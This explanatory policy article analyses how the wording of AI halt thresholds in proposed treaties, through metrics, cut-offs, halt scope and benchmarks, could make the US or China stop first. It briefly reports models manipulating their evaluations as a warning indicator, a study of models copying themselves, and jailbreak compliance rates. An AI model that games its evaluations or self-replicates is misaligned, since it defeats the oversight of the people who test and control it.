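# Negotiating the Definitions of AI Halt Thresholds to Favor Particular National Programs

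## What is an AI halt threshold, and what does a treaty have to define?

An AI halt threshold is the point at which an international agreement would require its parties to stop or pause the training or development of artificial intelligence. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. Researchers and policy writers have drafted several, and they disagree about where the threshold should lie and how to tell whether a program has crossed it. The disagreement matters politically because national programs advance unevenly, and the choice of what to measure can determine which of them has to stop first.

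The drafts concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Further training, called post-training, then shapes it for use. Developers don't program these abilities by hand, so they find out what a model can do mostly by testing it.

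Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One of Nvidia's H100 chips nominally performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so it would need about 320 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days, or longer in practice, since no cluster runs at its nominal speed. The *Summary* of a treaty draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt, cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first being GPT-4.

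A compute threshold limits the number of operations used to train a model, while a capability threshold limits what the model can do, such as run AI research without help. Compute is only a proxy for capability, but Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most rely on it. One reason is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws. Another is that developers can estimate a model's total compute before training starts, and governments can watch the short supply chain for chips. But better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year. Two of the reviewed proposals deal with this by revising the threshold, one at a yearly meeting in Geneva and the other as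 often as every couple of months.

A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but somebody has to build the model, or a good part of it, before anyone can test it, and the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change the results significantly, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is far short of helping an amateur build a weapon. Under a halt treaty, a state whose model has just crossed the threshold could therefore credibly argue that nothing dangerous has happened.

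### The proposals

The most detailed text is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, restrict research that makes models more capable, and bring AI chips into monitored facilities. The agreement targets superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which Scher and colleagues think would plausibly end in human extinction. They set the compute limit low on purpose because nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that makes the same case, has full treaty articles with commentary, and its drafters call their own numbers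 guesses.

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing what they call a conditional treaty, in which a compute threshold decides only which models undergo audits. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would have to be satisfied that a model poses no unacceptable risk. Otherwise, the states would have to pause its development. The halt threshold is therefore the institutes' judgment of a model's risk. They would also choose the compute threshold for audits.

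Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering and terror financing, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments should negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it may proceed. The parties would agree in advance on warning indicators: rapid growth in AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, sharp movement toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in compute use. If the indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, specified development steps would slow or pause. Before anyone could apply the indicators, the parties would have to set numbers for "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" or appoint someone to judge them.

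Older proposals in the Scholefield review differ by a factor of 10,000 on the compute level at which international rules would begin. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set it at 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. Crossing most of these thresholds would bring licensing, audits or monitoring rather than a halt. Some proposals add a higher level above which only a joint international laboratory may continue, and a few add a level above which everybody must stop. Bilge sets this last level at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues give no figure and would prohibit development beyond "unacceptable risk" until adequate controls exist.

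### The parts of a definition

An invented clause, short enough to take apart, contains most of the choices that negotiators would face:

> If any model trained after January 1, 2027 completes half of an agreed set of AI research tasks without human help, every party shall stop training general-purpose models, except models for medical use only.

Here the domain is AI research and the trigger capability is automating it. Negotiators could equally choose cyberattack (a model that finds and exploits software flaws unaided) or biology (a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen). Scholefield and colleagues quote a list of nine candidates, including deception, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself).

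The metric is the share of tasks completed, and the cut-off is half. Both are easy to write down in this case because a test can approximate the trigger. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity, which no inspector can measure ahead of time. The draft therefore uses a legal presumption that development beyond the treaty's training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors can then apply the compute limit without having to decide what counts as superintelligence.

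A treaty also has to define the unit that crosses the threshold, which is a model in the invented clause and a training run in the MIRI texts. The annotated draft defines a training run broadly, to include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even large searches for good training settings, if they update the model's parameters. Read literally, the limit applies to each run, so two successive rounds of post-training on one model would each have a separate allowance, although the treaty's agency would have to review each large one beforehand. Some metrics describe a company instead of a model, such as the share of its AI research that AI performs. A treaty could also set the threshold on the total training compute of all the laboratories in a state, which would treat a country with one big developer very differently from a country with six.

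The baseline date in the clause exempts every model from before 2027. The annotated draft also lets models that exist when the treaty enters into force stay in use, but it counts any further training of them as post-training, which has a ceiling one tenth of the general one. A state that finished a very large model a month before entry into force can therefore keep it, while a state that was a month late may not train an equivalent.

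The invented clause exempts medicine. Under the annotated draft, the agency's Executive Council could allow exceptions to the ceiling by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations. Bilge, Cass-Beggs and others would exempt a joint international laboratory, but Scholefield and colleagues would not. They also say their treaty should ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, which would rule out the exemption that is probably most tempting to governments.

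Finally, the words "every party" make the invented clause a collective halt, which binds all the parties as soon as any program crosses the threshold. An individual halt binds only the state whose program crossed it. If an American model were the first to complete half of the tasks, an individual halt would stop the American laboratories but let the Chinese ones keep training. A collective halt would stop both, including laboratories nowhere near the threshold.

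The existing drafts are not entirely clear about whether a halt applies to a single developer or more widely. Under the annotated draft, the ceiling applies to everyone, but a party that discovers a run above it has to report and halt that run, which is an individual halt. The agency may also pause a whole "class of training runs" when its monitoring finds worrying abilities, and such an order could apply to laboratories in other countries. The pause that Scholefield and colleagues propose applies to the model that failed its audit. Wagman, by contrast, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained, and it is hard to see how an individual halt could meet that condition.

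The invented clause also doesn't specify who may change it. Any number in an AI treaty will need revising, so the power to change it is close to being part of the definition. In both MIRI texts, the head of a technical body can change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency for thirty days, after which a council has to approve the change. In one text, the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by unanimous consent, so either could block a new number. In the annotated draft, the council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides by simple majority, so the United States and China would have two of the fifteen votes. The two countries would therefore have less control over later changes under the annotated draft, even if both texts started with the same ceiling.

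### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have not reached any of these choices. None of the agreements, statements or calls of late 2026 sets a halt threshold.

The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first dialogue took place during trade consultations in September. After Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence"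 throughout. Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Defining such an incident is a smaller version of the problem of defining a halt threshold, and the two governments announced the channel without publicly settling what counts as an incident.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It covers the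 use of AI, not its development. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards, and warned that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On November 23, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing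 regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A capability threshold would need common evaluation methods for its metric, but Guterres did not propose a cut-off or a halt.

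The Barbados summit also issued its own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reported that it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

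Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce.

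## Why does the wording decide which state stops first?

A national AI program may lead in writing software and trail in controlling robots, so its distance from a halt threshold depends on which abilities the negotiators pick and how they combine them.

### Two programs and one cut-off

All the numbers in this example are invented. Program A scores 96 on a software test and 84 on a robotics test. Program B scores 89 and 94. Every score rises by one point a month, and the cut-off is 100. Suppose for now that the treaty requires only the program that crosses the cut-off to stop all training, so the other program continues.

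If the metric is the software score, A crosses the threshold in month 4 and B in month 11. If it is the robotics score, B crosses in month 6 and A in month 16. Negotiators could also use both tests and require a halt when a program reaches 100 on either, or only when it reaches 100 on both.

| Rule | A crosses | B crosses | A's final scores (software / robotics) | B's final scores (software / robotics) |
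|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | month 4 | month 11 | 100 / 88 | 100 / 105 |
| Robotics | month 16 | month 6 | 112 / 100 | 95 / 100 |
| Either | month 4 | month 6 | 100 / 88 | 95 / 100 |
| Both | month 16 | month 11 | 112 / 100 | 100 / 105 |

A software threshold hurts A because A leads in software and reaches it first. B then trains for seven more months and ends level with A in software and 17 points ahead in robotics. Under a robotics threshold, A ends level with B in robotics and 17 points ahead in software. So each program wants the threshold set in the field where it trails.

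Changing "either" to "both" reverses the order in which the programs cross the threshold. Under "either," the program with the best single score stops first, which is A with its 96. Under "both," the program whose weaker score is higher stops first, which is B, since its 89 is above A's 84.

With a weighted average, negotiators can give software any weight w between 0 and 1, leaving 1 − w for robotics. A's average then starts at 84 + 12w and B's at 94 − 5w. A crosses first only if its average starts higher, which requires 17w > 10, or w above 10/17 (about 0.59). With equal weights, B crosses first, after 8.5 months against A's 10. With a weight of 0.6 on software, A crosses first by only about a week.

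A gains one point in both fields for each month it outlasts B, and B loses whatever A gains. Under the weighted average, with software weight w, A outlasts B by 10 − 17w months, which ranges from ten months if only robotics counts to minus seven if only software does. Under "both", A outlasts B by five months, as it would with a software weight of 5/17. Under "either", A stops two months before B, as it would with a weight of 12/17. Each of the four rules in the table is therefore equivalent to some value of w, and the negotiators are dividing a fixed quantity however they phrase the rule.

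If both programs grow at the same rate, the cut-off changes the date of the halt but not which program crosses first. If one grows faster, the cut-off can also change the order. Suppose B gains 1.5 points a month in software while A gains one. B catches up in month 14, when both score 110. Any software cut-off below 110 stops A first, and any cut-off above it stops B first. A proposal to raise the cut-off from 100 to 115 would therefore move A from first to second, though it could sound like a technical judgment about where danger begins.

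### When everybody stops at once

Under a collective halt, both programs stop when the first state crosses the threshold. That happens in month 4 under the software rule and the "either" rule, month 6 under the robotics rule, and month 11 under the "both" rule. If all scores rise at the same speed, A is seven points ahead in software and ten behind in robotics on all of these dates, so the choice of rule doesn't help either side relative to the other, and which state crosses first has no effect of its own.

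Each side's position on the day of the freeze is what matters. Suppose again that B gains 1.5 points a month in software. A's software lead is then five points in month 4, four in month 6, and a little over three in month 7, when B, at this faster pace, would satisfy the "both" rule. A wants the early freeze, so it should favor the software rule, even though A crosses first under it. B should favor a late freeze. A negotiator who assumed that every state wants its rival to cross first would misread both.

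A collective halt also gives a leader with a shrinking lead a reason to cross the threshold on purpose. A could put all its effort into the software test, reach 100 early and freeze B five or six points behind. Similarly, Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if a limit can be relaxed when a condition is met, AI developers would work to satisfy that condition whatever its intent, and other actors might spend resources on keeping the limit in place.

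The scope of the freeze can matter more than its date. If it covers only software, both programs carry on with robotics, and B reaches 100 there in month 6, ten months before A. If it covers everything from month 4, B stays at 98. B will therefore want robotics left out, and A will want it included. Each side would like the freeze to cover the field where the other is gaining and leave its own best field open.

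The trailing program's more basic objection is that a collective halt may make its position permanent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* questions whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead, and whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months and expects the signatories' incentives to depend sensitively on the size of that lead. A cap on training compute would probably not preserve the gap exactly, since a state could still catch up through better data and algorithms.

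### Bargaining over the definition

Political scientists worked out the logic of such disputes well before anyone proposed an AI halt. The conclusions here about halt thresholds are inferences from their work.

Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines how governments settled international rules for broadcasting, telecommunications, the radio spectrum and satellite observation of the earth. It argues that states could usually see that a deal would benefit them all, and that the hard part was choosing which deal. They agreed on the outcomes they wanted to avoid but disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that nobody can change to one party's benefit without hurting another. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting, no common rules emerged and the stronger states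 did what they pleased. Where power was more even, states agreed on rules, and their relative bargaining power determined whose preferences the rules reflected.

The software weight in the example behaves like a position on Krasner's frontier. If both governments prefer some halt to none, both prefer any value of w to no deal, but any change in w helps one side and hurts the other. Better test designers could make the tests more accurate but couldn't find a weight that both sides like best. Krasner also found that new technologies reopened settled questions because they changed which states had power. Radio spectrum allocation caused little conflict before the 1970s and a good deal afterwards. AI capabilities change within months, so states would probably push to reopen a settled definition much sooner.

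Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to treating bargaining and enforcement as rival explanations. States first have to decide which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then have to make it stick, and he modeled the two stages together. In the model a deal is a number z between 0 and 1. State 1 receives z per unit of time and state 2 receives 1 − z. Only two deals are feasible: x, which state 1 prefers, and y, which state 2 prefers. Each state holds out until one concedes, and while they wait they pay costs c1 and c2 for having no agreement. Both discount the future at a rate r, so a low r means that they care a lot about later years. If they don't agree at once, the expected wait is

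t = (x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

As the discount rate r approaches zero, the average wait for agreement grows without limit. A state that cares about the distant future expects to live with the terms for a long time, so better terms are worth more to it, and it loses relatively little from a year's delay. In Fearon's illustration, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one (x = 1, y = 0, both costs 5) and leaders discount by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they then agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait from one year to two. If the deals were closer together (x = 0.6, y = 0.4), the average wait at a 10 percent discount rate would be about ten weeks.

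A halt treaty would be long-lasting. Scher and colleagues want one that holds until superintelligence can be developed safely, with no set end date. Fearon's result therefore suggests that governments would fight hard over the definition because they would expect it to bind them for a long time. Frequent revision would weaken this effect, since a bad cut-off would disadvantage a state for only a few months, but governments would then fight over the rules for revising it.

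In Fearon's model, the two deals are worth the same whenever the states sign, but with AI their value can change during the talks, which could matter a good deal. In the invented example, A scores 108 and 96 after twelve months of talks, and B scores 101 and 106. B would then have to stop on the day of signature under all four rules, while A would still have four months left under the robotics rule or the "both" rule. Unless the cut-off rises during the talks, B has a strong reason to settle early.

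Fearon also admits that the theory's prediction is unclear when states can offer compromises of any size. In some models with full information, they agree immediately. A software weight can take any value, so the negotiators could in principle choose 10/17 and have both programs cross the threshold on the same day. They would need to know both sides' scores and rates of progress to find that number, but each side would have reasons to misstate its own.

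The enforcement stage limits how one-sided a definition can usefully be. Fearon shows that between equally powerful states an even deal is easier to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. For example, if cheating yields 2 per unit of time and each side loses 1 without a deal (invented values), his formula implies that an even deal (z = 0.5) can survive a detection lag about one and a half times as long as a lopsided one (z = 0.9). A state that negotiates a very favorable definition may therefore find that its rival breaks the treaty.

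In the version of the model where neither state knows how much the other suffers without an agreement, the state that suffers less holds out longer and usually gets its preferred deal. Fearon's example is John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, who wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles thought this gave the United States its maximum bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". A government that leads in AI could reason the same way, unless it believes that unrestrained development threatens its own survival. In that case delay would also harm it greatly, and its lead would give it much less leverage.

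### Definitions that inspectors can check

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections can reveal too much. Arming is expensive, so rivals should prefer an agreement that gives them the same balance of power at lower cost. Inspections could settle any doubt about cheating, but inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help the inspecting state win a war or an arms race. When they do, the states reach no deal. The model's results don't depend on how the two sides divide the gains. The basic version has only one arming state, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can arm.

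The history of arms control fits this reasoning well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and could be counted by spies. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could switch from civilian to military production and inspectors would have had to visit them. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material were.

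Fearon disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about how much a quarrel over definitions matters. Coe and Vaynman hold that states will agree on terms if inspectors can verify the deal safely. Fearon accepts that the superpowers could bargain seriously over missiles only after satellites let them count silos, but he finds that the main obstacles after that were whose missiles counted and at what relative levels. The two accounts are compatible if monitoring limits which definitions are available and states then bargain over which of those to use. For AI, this would mean that negotiators choose from a short list of metrics that both sides can check, some of which will favor one side.

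AI looks more like interwar aircraft than battleships. A training run for a commercial assistant and one for a military planner use the same chips, and inspectors who examined a model closely enough to score it could learn how to copy it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof technology. Coe and Vaynman agree that a neutral third party could in principle keep inspections from leaking such knowledge, but both states would have to trust it, and in Iraq the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams.

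Another option is to limit more than the dangerous activity. Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, which spies could have checked easily, though the ban would have greatly harmed civilian life. Similarly, a halt on all large training runs is easier to verify than a halt on dangerous training, but it costs the state with the largest commercial AI industry the most.

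A state can also use verification as a respectable reason to reject a definition that it dislikes for other reasons. Fearon notes that the American military's monitoring objections to the SALT I missile agreement were often "just acceptable cover for not liking the terms of the deal". In the worked example, A's best rule is the robotics threshold. Its diplomats could argue that software tests are too easy to fake, without mentioning which state would cross each threshold first.

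### Does a state want its rival to cross first?

States seek advantage through arms limits. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies three purposes of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that policymakers usually pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Coe and Vaynman summarize his finding as showing that the United States preferred to limit the types of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead. The AI equivalent is a halt threshold in the field where the rival is strongest.

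The evidence about AI is much thinner and is all commentary. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, expect regulations proposed by China to disadvantage the United States disproportionately. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. His wording suggests uneven terms, but he doesn't specify any. No government has published a halt threshold designed to make its rival stop first.

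The premise can also fail, first because of prestige. If crossing the threshold certifies that a country has built the most capable AI in the world, a state may want to be the one that crosses it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". A government that had promised to win would find it awkward to sign a treaty under which an international body announced that China had automated AI research first. Under an individual halt, the disadvantage of stopping would probably outweigh the embarrassment, but under a collective halt both sides stop anyway, so prestige could decide which wording a state prefers.

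A state may also hesitate to make its rival cross the threshold first if the rival would then leave the agreement. Finke assumes that the parties cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure, so their main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to their reputations. He recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build.

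Four months is shorter than the seven-month gap between A and B under the software rule. If A gave notice on the day it crossed, it would be free of the treaty in month 8 with a score of 100, and B would have reached 97. B's definition would have narrowed A's lead from seven points to three and ended the treaty. A could also anticipate the threshold, give notice at the start and never stop. It would need a pretext, since Finke's example of an extraordinary event is an outsider catching up. But under his assumptions, reputation would be the main restraint on A.

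Finally, a state that crosses a capability threshold has that capability. The annotated draft treaty lets existing models stay in use. Under a rule like that, A would stop training in month 4 and remain the only owner of a 100-point software model for seven months. If 100 marks the ability to break into a rival's networks, B has negotiated a rule under which A gets that ability first. B gains from A crossing first only if the threshold is well below the dangerous level, so that A stops before it has a decisive capability.

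If the danger is loss of control over the AI, both sides lose no matter which crosses the threshold first, so the sensible rule is the one that stops everybody soonest. Under an individual halt, "either" stops both programs by month 6, while the robotics and "both" rules let A train until month 16. A government in A's position that took this danger seriously should accept "either" even though A loses two months relative to B.

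But states that face the same danger may still prefer different wordings. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears even more that the other will get it first. A government that felt this way in A's position would still hold out for the robotics rule, which would let its own program train for twelve months longer than the "either" wording would.

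## How can the choice of capabilities and tests favor one country?

Nobody disputed the scores of the invented programs A and B, but evaluators disagree even about the size of the overall gap between the real American and Chinese programs.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, the gap that Finke assumes. The average covers three years and models up to December 2025, so it is a weak guide to the gap a year later.

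The US government estimates a slightly larger lag. Its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier, while the tests chosen by the developer implied a lag of about two months. In June, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

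The American lead looks much smaller when it is measured in percent. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), an overview of Stanford University's yearly AI survey, puts the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* traces that figure to Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at around 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, also quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who thinks China is two to three months behind.

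Not everyone sees the gap closing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's output). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to twelve months, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

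A 3 percent gap and an eight-month gap can both correctly describe the same lead. The percentage compares scores on one day, and the lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present score. If a test is close to its ceiling, a tiny difference in score can correspond to many months. The lag can also be measured in more than one way, because companies release models at intervals and two scores rarely match exactly. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes measuring it from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, from the nearest below, or from trend lines through both countries' models. Under an individual halt, the lag is roughly how long the follower could train before it had to stop too, so Washington would care a lot whether it was two months or eight.

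The lag may also depend on whether the leader keeps developing new models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an individual halt on American laboratories would also slow the Chinese ones, since they would have no newer American models to learn from. Crossing first would then set the United States back less than it set back program A.

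China leads in AI publications, citations, patent output and industrial robot installations, according to Stanford HAI. Yu Xiaohui, who used to run a Chinese government research academy for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks, though he also sees weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. Patents and citations make poor halt thresholds because they don't measure danger, but robots and language could both matter in choosing thresholds.

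### Who would cross first, trigger by trigger

Cyberattack is the trigger with the best evidence, and it would almost certainly stop the United States first. In July 2026, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest models managed to run any code they chose on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no active defenders,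 so the scores are weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded systems, but this limitation applies to both countries' models.

A threshold for automated AI research would probably also stop the United States first, though the evidence is less direct. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but not AI research. The closest test is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 passed about 42 percent of the hidden checks, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 80 percent. Yet GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding (writing software over many steps with tools), according to ChinaTechNews. Negotiators could instead measure the share of a company's research that AI performs, but only the company has those records, so it could delay crossing the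 threshold by counting differently.

Which country would first cross a threshold on help with biological weapons probably depends on whether the treaty covers what a model knows or what it will tell a user. Evidence on knowledge is thin. On FrontierScience, a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and biology, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 74. The gap suggests a small American lead, but the problems don't test weapons work. Evidence on refusals is much clearer. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, in a test that measured compliance and detail but not accuracy. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak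 (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. So a clause on models that "provide" dangerous help would probably apply to Chinese models first, while a clause on models "able to provide" it would probably apply to American models first.

A Chinese model came out ahead in an early comparison of autonomous replication by a Chinese team. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B created a separate running copy of itself in 90 percent of trials and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in 50 percent. This was an easy version of the trigger because the models already had access to their own weights and didn't have to steal anything, pay for servers or hide from anyone. Both models are also long out of date. A harder version, in which the model must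 break into other computers to copy itself, would overlap with the cyber tests and would probably reverse the order.

A trigger on the release of open-weight models would restrict China first, because Chinese developers release them more often than their American rivals. CAISI judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance that customers want, and called open release a deliberate Chinese strategy. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and May 2026. If a treaty banned the open release of models more capable than the best closed model on the day of signature, and this gap held, Chinese developers would reach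 the limit in about four months. The American company whose model set the limit would be unaffected as long as it kept its models closed.

American companies publish weights too, among them OpenAI with gpt-oss and Google with Gemma 4, but they would lose less from a clause restricting open-weight models. The United States also has a commercial reason, besides safety, to want such a clause. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A Chinese negotiator could respond by proposing limits on models that outsiders cannot examine, which would not affect the open Chinese models.

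China leads in industrial robotics, at least if the metric counts machines. It accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW, and installs them at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But many industrial robots repeat fixed motions and need little AI. A threshold based on how well a model controls an unfamiliar robot could rank the countries differently, and neither CAISI's tests nor the installation figures measure this. Military robotics is even harder to compare, because armed forces rarely publish test results. According to the think-tank report that Huxiu translated, Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, though power consumption and delays have kept them from wide deployment. This is evidence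 about language models in headquarters, so using it to rank the two countries' autonomous weapons would be guesswork.

CAISI's published comparisons also include no test for mass surveillance. If the metric were the number of people under AI observation, China would probably cross the threshold first, given the size of the state's camera networks. If it were a model's ability to sift large volumes of intercepted messages, the general American lead suggests that the United States would cross first. Each government would have a reason to dismiss the other's metric as irrelevant. Both also have security services that would prefer to have no metric.

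### How the test can change the order

Negotiators who agreed on a capability would still have to agree on a test. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows how much can depend on that. It used nine benchmarks, with these scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
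| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

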